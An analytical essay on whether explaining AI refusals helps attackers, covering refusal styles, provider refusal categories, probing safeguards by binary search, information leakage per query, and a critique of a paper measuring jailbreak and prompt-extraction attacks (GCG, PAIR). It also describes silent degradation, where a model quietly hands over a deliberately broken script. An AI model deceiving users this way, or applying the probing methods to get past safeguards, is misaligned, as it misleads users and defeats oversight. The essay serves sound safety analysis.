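# Do Refusal Explanations Help Determined Attackers?

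## What a refusal can tell the person refused

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests. Sometimes the model itself writes the refusal because its developer trained it to. In other cases, a separate model called a classifier reads requests or answers and flags those in a prohibited category. Trained refusals and classifiers are both safeguards, a term for anything that stops an AI system from giving harmful help.

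Developers of a safeguard have to decide what to tell users when it refuses a request. A bare refusal gives no reason. A refusal explanation is any reason given with the refusal, from the name of a policy area to the exact part of the request that caused the trouble. Both honest users and determined attackers may receive these messages. An honest user who meets a false refusal, meaning the refusal of a legitimate request, hopes for a recovery, meaning that the task gets done after all. A determined attacker is anyone, at any skill level, who seeks prohibited help and keeps trying after a refusal. Both are likely to reword the request and send it again. People disagree about whether a reason helps the honest user more than the attacker.

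### One request, five replies

The administrator of a small hotel's booking site might learn that it runs an old plug-in with a publicly known flaw. If the hotel's manager won't pay for an upgrade without proof, the administrator might ask an AI system for a script that demonstrates the flaw on the hotel's own server. The request is dual-use because a thief who wants the guests' card numbers could use the same script, and its wording doesn't prove who sent it. A system that won't write the script can respond in at least five ways.

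| Form of refusal | The reply | What the administrator learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent degradation | A script that looks complete but cannot trigger the flaw, with no notice | Nothing true; a failed run suggests that the server is safe | Nothing at first; a test exposes the failure but not its cause |
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | That this route is closed, but not what to change | That this wording fails |
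| Named policy area | "I can't help, because this could enable cyber harm." | That the security content is the obstacle | The same, which someone asking for an exploit mostly knew |
| Specific element | "I can explain the flaw, but I can't write code that runs commands on the server." | Which part to drop | Which part to disguise, split up or find elsewhere |
| Suggested alternative | "I can write a check that reports whether your plug-in version is affected." | Another way to convince the manager | What is still on offer, and so roughly where the line runs |

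Silent degradation, the practice behind a public dispute in June 2026 over hidden safeguards, is the only one of the five that can leave the administrator worse off than no reply. Its appeal is that it also confuses the attacker the most.

How useful a named policy area is to an attacker depends on what they were trying to hide. An attacker who openly asks for an exploit learns almost nothing from the word "cyber" in a refusal, but one who disguised the same request as a question about hotel accounting learns that the disguise failed.

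A refusal can offer an alternative without giving a reason, and some alternatives suit one reader much better than the other. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company's Daybreak programme began offering approved defenders two tiers of access in August 2026, for use in explicitly authorised engagements. A refusal could point the administrator to this programme, where access depends on OpenAI's approval and not on clever wording. The thief could read the same sentence and get little from it, though the administrator of a small hotel might not be approved either.

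### Who writes the refusal, and whether the reason is the cause

Most refusals that models write themselves give a reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the 3,200 results. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing what the prompt asked. Of those replies, 70% gave an ethical reason (the request was harmful, illegal or improper), 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed inability. The refusals without a reason came largely from older models. They made up 92% of GPT-4o's refusals and 77% and 68% of those from two Llama 3.1 models, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time. Models also offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and supplied a substitute in 39%.

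These figures describe mostly deserved refusals, because an existing filter had labelled every prompt unsafe. A false refusal, such as one given to a hotel administrator, may be worded differently. The coding also does not record how specific a reason was. It would count both "That would be harmful" and a sentence identifying the offending line of code as ethical reasons, though the second could help an attacker far more.

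In another 2% of cases, Li and colleagues received only an error indicating that a safety filter had blocked the request, which they describe as "in some ways a maximally bare refusal". Such filters are part of the provider's service, not the model, which matters when comparing refusals. For its Safety Index, *Toward a safer future* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis ran proprietary models through the providers' services but ran open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, locally and without safety classifiers. An attacker who runs such a model on their own computer gets only the refusals that its training produces.

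The reason a model gives for a refusal may not be the real cause. The model generates its explanation as it generates any other text, and training has shaped that text towards wording that people or grading programs prefer, which doesn't guarantee that the explanation is accurate. Li and colleagues found that even the announcement of a refusal is unreliable. Models sometimes announced one and then answered anyway, or did the reverse, so the researchers classified each response by what it delivered. This evidence is indirect because it concerns whether a model declined, not why. Their distinction between ethical and rule-based reasons also suggests that a stated reason may not reveal the cause. That distinction depends on where the model places responsibility for the refusal, and the same trained-in rule could produce "my guidelines forbid this" in one model and "this is wrong" in another.

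A classifier's label is more closely tied to the decision because it comes from the component that made the decision. But the label is coarse, and it can be wrong about the person. If the administrator then asks the chatbot why the request failed, its answer is a guess unless the developer passes the label along, because the chatbot did not make the decision.

When the stated reason for a refusal is mistaken, the administrator and the thief both rewrite the wrong sentence. Any argument about what explanations reveal therefore has to allow for some of them being wrong.

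### What providers disclose

The clearest example of a structured explanation is in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude models. When a classifier declines a request, the developer's program receives a normal response whose stop reason is "refusal". Two fields then carry the explanation. The `category` field names the policy area, and the `explanation` field holds a sentence for people to read. The documentation lists five categories:

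- `cyber`, for requests that could enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development
- `bio`, for requests that could enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods
- `frontier_llm`, for requests that could help to develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict
- `reasoning_extraction`, for requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer
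- `general_harms`, for anything else under Anthropic's usage policy

For every category except `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic warns that benign or beneficial work can also trigger the classifier. Both fields are empty when a refusal fits no named category, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent. The explanation in the sample response, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", only restates the category. So the hotel administrator would get the third form of refusal in the table and would not find out which part of the request caused it.

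Anthropic returns the fields explaining a refusal to the developer, who decides whether to show them to users. This can make the explanation easier to get for a technically able attacker than for an ordinary honest user. An attacker with a developer account can read the refusal category directly, while an honest user of someone else's chatbot may see only an apology.

Anthropic gives more detail about `reasoning_extraction`, but in its documentation rather than in the refusal. It describes the usual triggers, such as a scratchpad section that the model must fill in before answering, or a field for reasoning in structured output. It suggests asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, and reminds developers that the offending words may be in a tool description rather than the user's message. A developer whose reworded request still fails can contact support with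 the request's identification number. The advice identifies specific elements of a request, and anyone can look it up. Developers can easily trigger this category by accident, for example with an output format copied from an older project.

Developers can set Anthropic's service to retry a declined request on a fallback model, if Anthropic recommends one for that category of refusal. The fallback model may be less capable, but the response names the model that answered, marks where the handoff happened, and gives the category of the refusal. Unlike with silent degradation, the developer knows that the user may have received a weaker answer. For some categories, Anthropic also charges for the refused request to discourage large-scale attempts at circumvention.

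OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a training method, introduced with GPT-5, that grades the model's answer. Earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this choice suits dual-use subjects badly, because a model can often answer such a request safely at a high level even where the details would help someone with bad intentions. The newer method penalises answers that break OpenAI's safety policies, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards safe answers for being helpful, whether they meet the request directly or give an "informative refusal" with safe alternatives.

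OpenAI's example is a request for the exact current, battery type, wire length and circuit resistance needed to set off fireworks from 25 metres away. The older o3 model treated the request as innocent and calculated the numbers. GPT-5 refused and listed what it would not supply: the currents, batteries, lead lengths, resistances and misfire probability. It gave harmful or unsafe use as the reason, told the user to get the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist for the vendor or a circuit model that used symbols instead of numbers. This refusal combines the fourth and fifth forms in the table, and for someone running a licensed display it is much more useful than "I'm sorry, I can't help with that".

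OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3, and that its unsafe answers were less severe. This is only weak evidence in favor of explaining refusals, because the training changed the whole answer and not only the reason attached to it. The reported comparison also scored responses to prompts, and did not test what happens when an attacker reads the list of withheld items and asks for them one at a time. Neither of the two training goals that OpenAI describes checks that the stated reason was the true one.

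### What the published rules require

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the assistant should be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction, with an exception for privileged information. This guidance follows a remark about instructions beyond the assistant's capabilities, so it is unclear how far it applies to refusals on safety grounds. It also does not require the assistant to give a reason. OpenAI says separately that people using its own consumer products should have transparency into "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", but it adds that it provides this mainly by publishing the Spec, so an individual refusal need not repeat the reasons.

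Attackers can read the document too. OpenAI said an earlier version was meant to cover all the reasons its models should refuse, so the general list of prohibited areas is no secret. But a reader can't tell from it which rule led a model to refuse a particular request.

OpenAI has updated the Spec at least twice since then, on August 18 and October 29, 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The October update, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The value appears to count against silent degradation, because a model that hands over a deliberately broken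 script as if it worked is hardly truthful about what it does. It does not obviously count against a bare refusal, which is truthful, though incomplete.

The October update also removed most of the Spec's detailed style guidance, so older advice on how to phrase a refusal may no longer apply. The commitment to transparency about rules and reasons probably survived, because it was in the section on red-line principles, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that those principles did not change. He also contrasts the Spec, which consists of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which stresses character and virtue. An approach like Anthropic's leaves more to the model's judgement in each case.

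### The two positions

One side of the dispute holds that withholding the reasons for a refusal gives very little protection. A skilled attacker can learn what a safeguard blocks by probing, or sending varied requests to see which get through. An adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt based on earlier responses, only needs to tell success from failure, and even a bare refusal reveals that. On this view, withholding reasons mostly hurts honest users. An explanation would save a skilled attacker a few attempts, but it would save the hotel administrator an afternoon. The administrator has one legitimate task, doesn't want to send 50 variations of it, and may well not know that checking the version number would be enough.

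The other side holds that even if an explanation saves each attacker only a few attempts, withholding it is worthwhile because there are many attackers. Probing takes patience and some understanding of how safeguards fail, and every blocked request gives the provider another chance to notice a pattern and close the account. A refusal that names the offending element reduces the probing an attacker has to do. The people it helps most may be those who would otherwise have given up, since someone who cannot work out why a request failed may be able to follow a plain explanation. On this view, experts' ability to manage without them does not justify providing explanations, because the safeguard is also meant to stop everyone else.

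Each side has a different kind of attacker in mind and can accept most of what the other says about theirs. They disagree about how much of an explanation an attacker would easily have found anyway, and about how many attackers would not have found it. Li and colleagues note that the reason given for a refusal may affect whether users change their behaviour, distrust the model or simply rephrase, but they studied the models' output, not what people did with it.

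### Marginal advantage

The dispute is over the marginal advantage an explanation gives an attacker, which is the extra success or saved effort compared with a bare refusal. Evidence that attackers sometimes beat a system that explains its refusals doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the attackers might have succeeded just as often without them. A fair comparison keeps the safeguard and its decisions the same and changes only the words the attacker reads.

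Attack success rate gives this a simple form. It is the share of harmful objectives that an attacker achieves within a set budget of attempts. Write S<sub>bare</sub>(n) for the rate after n attempts against bare refusals, and S<sub>expl</sub>(n) for the rate when each refusal carries an explanation. The marginal advantage in success is then

S<sub>expl</sub>(n) − S<sub>bare</sub>(n).

The answer can depend heavily on n, the number of attempts allowed per objective. Suppose an attacker has 100 objectives and 50 attempts at each, and achieves 30 of them with or without explanations. At that budget, explanations give no marginal advantage in success. But if the typical success comes on the 20th attempt against bare refusals and on the 8th with explanations, then explanations cut the attempts needed by more than half. If the provider closes accounts after ten refusals, the attacker would succeed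 more often with explanations, because the account would be closed before most of the successes against bare refusals could happen.

Finding out whether explanations lower the skill an attack requires means comparing people of different ability. Suppose experts achieve 30 of every 100 objectives with or without explanations, while novices achieve 5 without them and 15 with them. Explanations would have tripled the novices' success, but a test that recruited only experts would show no effect.

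## What attackers can learn without an explanation

Unless the provider hides the refusal itself, every attempt shows the attacker whether the model refused. Automated searches can work from that yes-or-no signal alone, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay about one of Anthropic's models, points out.

Providers also publish the subjects they prohibit, as Anthropic does with its refusal categories, so an attacker can read the list before sending a request. Some people argue from these two facts that explanations add little.

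### A spam filter with one hidden number

Suppose a mail service blocks any message with more links than a secret limit, which is a whole number from 0 to 127. A spammer sends an advert with 200 links, and the service blocks it. The spammer has learned nothing about the limit yet, because 200 is higher than all 128 possible values.

From here the spammer can halve the possibilities with each message. Suppose the limit is 37.

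| Trial | Links in the message | Result | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Blocked | 0 to 63 |
| 2 | 32 | Delivered | 32 to 63 |
| 3 | 48 | Blocked | 32 to 47 |
| 4 | 40 | Blocked | 32 to 39 |
| 5 | 36 | Delivered | 36 to 39 |
| 6 | 38 | Blocked | 36 or 37 |
| 7 | 37 | Delivered | 37 |

Seven trials are enough whatever the limit is, because halving 128 seven times leaves 1. If the service had answered the original advert with "Blocked: the limit is 37 links", the spammer could have skipped all seven. Widening the range would not help the service much, since doubling the number of possible limits adds only one trial. The service would need about a million possible limits to make the search last 20 trials.

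The explanation can save a spammer at most seven tries. A spammer content with 30 links could send 30 and get through on the first try without it. A vaguer explanation, such as "too many links", would save no tries for a spammer who already knew that the filter counts links.

### When any of ten features could be the cause

Now suppose the filter checks ten features, including links, exclamation marks, capital letters and recipients. Each has its own secret limit between 0 and 127, and the filter blocks any message that exceeds at least one limit. The spammer sends an advert with 200 of each feature, and the filter blocks it.

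With bare refusals, the spammer can test one feature at a time, keeping the other nine at zero so that they can't cause a refusal. Finding each limit takes seven trials, so finding all ten takes 70. If each refusal instead states one limit that the message broke, the spammer learns the first limit from the original refusal, corrects that feature, resends the advert and learns the next. Nine more messages reveal the other nine limits, which saves 61 trials. A refusal that listed all ten limits would save all 70.

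The saving grows more slowly when only one feature is at fault. If the spammer knows that just one of the ten features is over its limit, they can identify it in at most four trials by removing half of the remaining possible features at a time, then find the limit in seven more.

The number of attempts needed grows much faster when the parts matter only in combination, because each failure then rules out very little. A password is the extreme case. There are 26<sup>4</sup>, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords, and a reply of "wrong" eliminates only one. If the reply also showed which letters were in the right place, 26 guesses would always be enough.

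AI providers' classifiers fall somewhere between the link filter and the password. A classifier learns its rule from examples of allowed and prohibited requests, so there is no list of separate features to test, and changing one phrase can alter the effect of the others. But similar requests usually get the same result, so a failed attempt rules out more than one wording. The number of attempts an explanation saves therefore depends on the classifier and can't be estimated from the toy filter.

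### Attempts saved times the cost of an attempt

Suppose an attacker needs n<sub>bare</sub> attempts to succeed against bare refusals and n<sub>expl</sub> attempts when refusals carry explanations. If each attempt costs c, counting money, time and risk, the attacker's total cost is n<sub>bare</sub> × c in the first case and n<sub>expl</sub> × c in the second. The difference is what the explanation is worth:

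marginal advantage ≈ (n<sub>bare</sub> − n<sub>expl</sub>) × c.

The 61 trials saved on the ten-feature filter are worth about six cents if each message costs a tenth of a cent, and $122 if each costs two dollars.

The rule is only approximate. It assumes that the attacker eventually succeeds with or without explanations. For someone who would otherwise have given up or run out of attempts, the advantage is a higher attack success rate rather than saved effort. The rule also assumes that every attempt takes the same effort, which is often false.

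Security engineers call a similar calculation the work factor. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, illustrated it with a four-letter password, which might be adequate against someone typing each guess at a terminal but is a minor barrier to a computer that tries a million a second. At five seconds a guess, a person would need 26 days without a break to try every password, while the computer would need less than half a second. They also warned that many protection mechanisms don't allow such a calculation, because the only way past them is to find a mistake, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. This is probably true of most safeguards on AI systems.

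Web developers have had a similar argument about login pages. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues software weaknesses, recommends one message for both a wrong username and a wrong password. Separate messages would help a forgetful user, but they would also let an attacker confirm which usernames exist. Kevin Burke argues in the blog post *Invalid Username or Password* that the vague message protects nothing, because anyone can type an email address into the same site's sign-up page to find out whether it has an account. In terms of the rule, separate messages would save an attacker almost no attempts, while the vague message still makes it harder for honest users to log in.

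Burke's argument holds only while attackers can still use the other route. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web security non-profit, tells developers to block that route by giving equally vague replies on the registration and password-recovery pages. It also warns that a slower reply can reveal that the username was right. OWASP accepts that vague messages may confuse legitimate users and drive some away, and suggests that developers decide based on how critical the application is.

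### Kerckhoffs's principle

Opponents of secrecy can also cite a much older rule. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not need to be secret and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, which users can change, has to stay secret. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the same idea to computers, calling it "open design", and added that it is unrealistic to expect any widely distributed system to stay secret.

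Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) brought the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They tell researchers who test a defence to assume that the attacker knows everything about how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret, but it should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers chosen afresh for each query can qualify, but a fixed set added to every output does not, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

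The boundary that a learned classifier draws between allowed and blocked requests meets both conditions poorly. A provider can replace it by retraining, but that takes data, computing time and new checks for false refusals. The new version must also enforce the same policy, so most requests will fall on the same side as before. The design also lets attackers extract the boundary, because every visible verdict shows which side a request falls on.

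*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes an image classifier that transforms each picture with a secret key before classifying it. The defender can change the key by retraining the model, which is much more work than changing a password. A similar key for text requests would at best hide the classifier's quirks, because the classifier would still have to block a request for malware under every key.

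So the principle counts against a safeguard that works only while nobody knows what it blocks, but it doesn't show that explanations are harmless. Cryptographers can safely publish a cipher's design because an attacker still needs the key, whereas a classifier has no key. Saltzer and Schroeder also recorded a dissenting view, held especially by people used to military security. On this view, a system should not depend on secrecy, but its design should stay secret anyway because that can make a break-in harder and, especially, more likely to be detected.

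Engineers can accept Kerckhoffs's principle and still prefer to refuse without an explanation, because the principle concerns the design of a system, while an explanation is feedback on one attempt. The design of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, is public, yet its designers chose to make its error messages less informative. Version 1.0 had a separate alert for data that failed to decrypt properly. A correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2006), the official list of errors in internet standards, clarifies that version 1.1 forbids this alert because distinguishing that failure from another may have permitted certain attacks.

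### Swire's hidden pit

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire explains why soldiers value secrecy while programmers distrust it. He starts with the example of a pit covered by leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but one who survives will walk round it the next time and may tell friends where it is. Secrecy therefore becomes less useful as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one, and share more of what they learn.

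In Swire's software example, hackers could break into a program in twelve ways, but eleven of them have traps that permanently freeze it. An attacker with one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of ruining it, while one with many copies can try every way in. The security specialist Dave Aitel objected that an attacker would never need a second copy, because anyone can run a program as often as they like. In a reply that Aitel (2004) quoted on a mailing list, Swire said this objection fails when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access.

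Most commercial AI models run on the provider's systems, and the provider can limit the number of attempts. In other ways, their classifiers resemble the software that Swire thought secrecy protects poorly. Attackers can come back, learn something from each verdict, and publish any wording that worked. As that knowledge spreads, an explanation also becomes less useful to attackers, because it can save them only the attempts they would still need to make without it.

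Explanations do the most damage when attackers don't share what they learn. If a thousand spammers each search for the link limit alone, they need up to 7,000 trials in total, and an explanation saves them all of those. If the first spammer to find the limit posts it online, the explanation saves at most seven. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers followed scripts they could not repair when a step failed. Such differences in skill also affect how much an explanation helps. But this evidence comes from interviews in 2001, and Swire himself called for systematic research.

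A defender can also make attackers' maps useless by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, and Swire recommended that computer defences shift in a similar way. Retraining a classifier partly does this by closing gaps that attackers have found, though it may open others. An explanation probably helps attackers most just after retraining, when wordings that used to work no longer do. Unlike a pit, which can go anywhere, a retrained classifier still has to enforce the same policy. What attackers know about the general area it blocks therefore still applies, though that much is already public. Knowing which exact phrase caused a refusal is more useful at first but goes out of date sooner.

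Swire makes an exception for surveillance. An intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing, so the camera's location can stay secret through any number of intrusions. An AI provider's methods for spotting suspicious accounts are like the camera. The provider could explain why it declined a request without revealing what would lead it to close an account.

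In the version Swire published in 2004, disclosure can also help defenders. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he concluded that defenders gain more when a system has many outside users and its owner can't inform only the friendly ones. That fits AI providers, which often can't tell the hotel administrator from the thief. But the fit is imperfect, because Swire's outside users can often install a fix themselves, while an AI provider's customers can only report a false refusal and wait.

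All of this depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt, and Adam Shostack argued in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. A defender who underestimates it may assume that attackers need weeks to work out something they can learn much sooner. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard, and concluded that if attackers need only enough information to keep trying until something works, there is less reason to withhold the rest.

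### What an attempt costs

The objection to this whole argument is that each attempt takes effort or other resources. Even if an explanation saves an attacker only a few attempts, those may be demanding ones, and the provider has some control over how demanding they are.

There is evidence that attackers care about effort. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, starts from the large up-front effort of developing an attack on a software flaw. It predicts that mass attackers will mostly choose flaws that are easy to exploit, use only one per version of a program, and be slow to take up new ones. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions. The study covers the effort of building attacks on ordinary software, not the effort of sending a chatbot one more message, but it still counts against the assumption that a determined attacker will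 make any number of attempts.

Rate limits cap the number of requests in a given period, so an attack that needs more attempts can take longer. With a limit of 20 a day, the 70 trials against the ten-feature filter would take four days, while the nine trials needed with explanations would fit into one. The extra days protect the service only if someone notices the pattern in that time and acts. Requests that Anthropic refuses count against its rate limits in every category.

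Attackers can spread the cost of an account ban over several attempts. If a new account costs $20 and the provider closes it after ten refusals, each refusal costs the attacker an extra $2. At that price, the 61 saved trials were worth $122, assuming all of them would have ended in refusals.

Some penalties rise with each failure. OWASP describes login systems that lock an account for one second after the first failed attempt and double the wait after each further failure. Under this rule, the attacker who succeeds on the 20th attempt against bare refusals would wait 2<sup>19</sup> − 1 seconds over 19 failures, or about six days. With explanations, the same attacker succeeds on the 8th attempt and would wait about two minutes over seven failures. The 12 attempts saved by the explanations account for nearly all of the waiting.

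To discourage circumvention at scale, Anthropic charges for some refusals. When a classifier declines a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic bills for it in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories, at the normal rates of the model that ran it. It does not bill for such refusals under `cyber` or `general_harms`, or when the refusal has no named category. Anthropic says the billed categories are those where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026. If a refusal comes partway through an answer, Anthropic bills for the request and the partial output whatever the category.

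The charge is small for one person typing requests by hand. Providers price by the token, a fragment of text, and the refused request in Anthropic's sample response is 412 tokens long. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a billed refusal of that length would cost about 0.4 cents, and 70 of them would cost 29 cents. Collecting 100,000 of them with a program would cost $412. Billing therefore does little to stop a patient individual, and an explanation would save that person very little money.

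All of these burdens also fall on legitimate users. The hotel administrator's request belongs to the `cyber` category, so Anthropic would not bill for a refusal that came before any output. But each failed rewording would count against the rate limit the administrator needs for other work.

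## How much information an explanation adds

How many attempts an explanation saves depends on how much the attacker learns from it beyond the refusal itself. Information theory measures this in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if the asker thought both answers equally likely. Each trial against the spam filter's link limit provided one bit, so finding the limit among 128 possibilities took seven trials.

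### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose one phrase in a request caused a refusal, and the attacker thinks that any of 16 phrases is equally likely to be the cause. Call the cause T, for target. The attacker's uncertainty about T, which information theorists call its entropy and write as H(T), is log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits, because halving 16 possibilities four times leaves one. If a clue X always narrows the field to four phrases, 2 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information between the clue and the target is the difference:

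I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

A clue that has nothing to do with the target has a mutual information of zero, and no clue can provide more than H(T).

The decision to refuse or answer also gives the attacker information. Because there are only two possible outcomes, each decision provides at most one bit, and less if the attacker could predict it. An attacker who correctly expects a refusal 99% of the time learns at most 0.08 bits per attempt on average from the decisions. Refusals without explanations are therefore least informative when a safeguard blocks almost everything the attacker tries.

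### What the message adds to the decision

An explanation arrives with a refusal, so a fair measure counts only what the attacker didn't already learn from the refusal. Write D for the decision and M for the message. The message's contribution is the conditional mutual information

I(M;T|D) = H(T|D) − H(T|D,M),

which is the average drop in uncertainty about T from reading the message, for someone who already knows the decision. The two contributions add up to the information in the whole reply:

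I(D,M;T) = I(D;T) + I(M;T|D).

In the earlier example, the system has just refused a request with 16 suspect phrases. The third row of the table assumes that these phrases fall into four policy areas, with four phrases in each.

| What the message does | Phrases still possible | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no reason | 16 | 0 |
| Names a policy area that covers all 16 phrases | 16 | 0 |
| Names one of four policy areas | 4 | 2 |
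| Names the phrase | 1 | 4 |

An attacker who openly asks for an exploit is in the second row, and one who disguises the request as a question about hotel accounting may be in the third. Naming the phrase saves an attacker the most trials, because finding it from bare refusals alone would take about four more.

These figures assume that the message is accurate. If it names the right phrase half the time and one of the other 15 at random otherwise, it adds about 1.05 bits instead of 4. That figure applies to an attacker who knows how unreliable the messages are. An attacker who trusts them will waste attempts on the wrong phrase, and mutual information does not measure that loss.

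The number of possible messages also limits how much information an explanation can add. Anthropic's `category` field can hold one of five names or be empty, so it can add at most log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 2.6 bits, to a refusal, whatever the attacker wants to know. It will usually add less, because some categories are more likely than others for any given request. A sentence written for a particular refusal has a higher limit, because it can say many more things.

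How much information an explanation adds depends heavily on what the information is about. "I can't write code that runs commands on the server" identifies the cause of the refusal almost completely, which can amount to several bits. But a thief who needs exactly that code may learn very little about which wording would produce it.

### Kaneko and Baldwin's formula

In October 2025, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a way to convert bits into attempts. Let Z be everything an attacker sees in response to one query, T the property the attacker wants to learn, and ε the chance of failure the attacker will accept. Their theorem puts the minimum number of queries at

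N = log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) / I,

where I is the most that a single reply can reveal about T, in bits. They state it for every attacker, including adaptive ones.

For a 1% chance of failure, log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.01) is about 6.64. The formula then gives about 664 queries if each reply leaks 0.01 bits, 66 if it leaks 0.1 bits, and 13 if it leaks 0.5 bits. Doubling the leak halves the number of queries. Greater reliability takes relatively few extra queries, since cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number.

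If the formula held for refusal explanations, a provider could largely determine how much they help an attacker by estimating the bits of information in each kind of message and calculating how many attempts it saves.

### What the experiments measured

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini (which their charts label "GPT-4"), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2, and two versions of Llama 4. They used three kinds of attack on the OLMo and Llama models: attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, attempts to recover text that they had made the model forget, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a harmful answer past the model's safeguards. They used only jailbreaks on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1.

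The researchers varied what the attacker could see:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the model's visible reasoning
- the answer and its token probabilities
- all three

Token probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each fragment of text. An attacker can use them to tell when the model came close to complying, even if the wording of its refusals never changes.

Two of the attack methods were adaptive. Greedy coordinate gradient adds a string of tokens to the request and changes them one at a time, keeping whichever token most raises the likelihood of words of acceptance relative to words of refusal. PAIR gives the refusal to a second model, which rewrites the request. A third, non-adaptive attack repeatedly paraphrased the original request without using the replies. Every attack stopped at 2,000 queries. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier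 flagged the answer as harmful, though a flagged answer may not have been useful.

Nobody can directly calculate the mutual information between a page of text and the success of an attack. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small language model to estimate it with three methods. Each method should in theory give a figure no higher than the true one, and they used the largest estimate.

They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak, with both on logarithmic scales, so a slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the queries. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes of the seven models all lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For the paraphrasing attack, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so a larger leak led to little or no consistent reduction in queries when the attacker did not use it.

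The paper's text reports that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but its table gives a p-value of 0.039 for one of DeepSeek-R1's slopes, below the usual threshold of 0.05. This hardly matters, because with so many slopes to test, one such result is likely by chance, and DeepSeek-R1's average slope was still −1.03.

Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries, those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen. The direction of this reduction is more certain than its size. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin say that exposing both signals cut the number of queries roughly tenfold, and also that the median for jailbreaks fell from thousands to tens. The high end is especially uncertain because attacks were limited to 2,000 queries, and an attack that was still failing at that point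 might have needed any number more.

### A target that one reply settles

The formula fails on a simple case. Suppose the target is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely, and the model's reply states it correctly. The reply carries one bit, and the attacker always learns the answer from one query. Yet the formula requires 6.6 queries for a 1% chance of failure and about 20 for a one-in-a-million chance. This case meets all the conditions of the theorem, so the theorem is false as stated.

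The error is in the use of Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s that limits how much uncertainty can remain about something that a person guesses correctly most of the time. The proof begins soundly. After N replies, the attacker's remaining uncertainty is at least H(T) − N × I. If the attacker is wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time, Fano's inequality puts a ceiling on that uncertainty, and the proof replaces the ceiling with the larger quantity log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε). Together these give

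N × I > H(T) − log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε).

The next line of the proof instead has N × I ≥ log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε), which drops H(T) and reverses the sign of the other term. For the yes-or-no question at ε = 0.01, the valid version shows only that N × I is more than 1 − 6.64 = −5.64, which is true of any attack, including one that sends no queries. The version of the paper that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has the same proof.

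Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the correct form for a yes-or-no target with equal odds:

N × I ≥ 1 − h(ε),

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. At ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.92 bits. The minimum is then 92 queries at 0.01 bits each, 10 at 0.1 bits and 2 at 0.5 bits, instead of 664, 66 and 13. A reply that carries a full bit can settle the matter at once, as it should.

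These figures may not hold when the attacker adapts. Scarlett and Cevher point out that once the attacker chooses queries based on earlier replies, the possible values of the target may no longer be equally likely. A later reply can then carry more information than the same reply would have at the start. The figures still hold if no reply leaks more than the stated amount at any stage of the attack.

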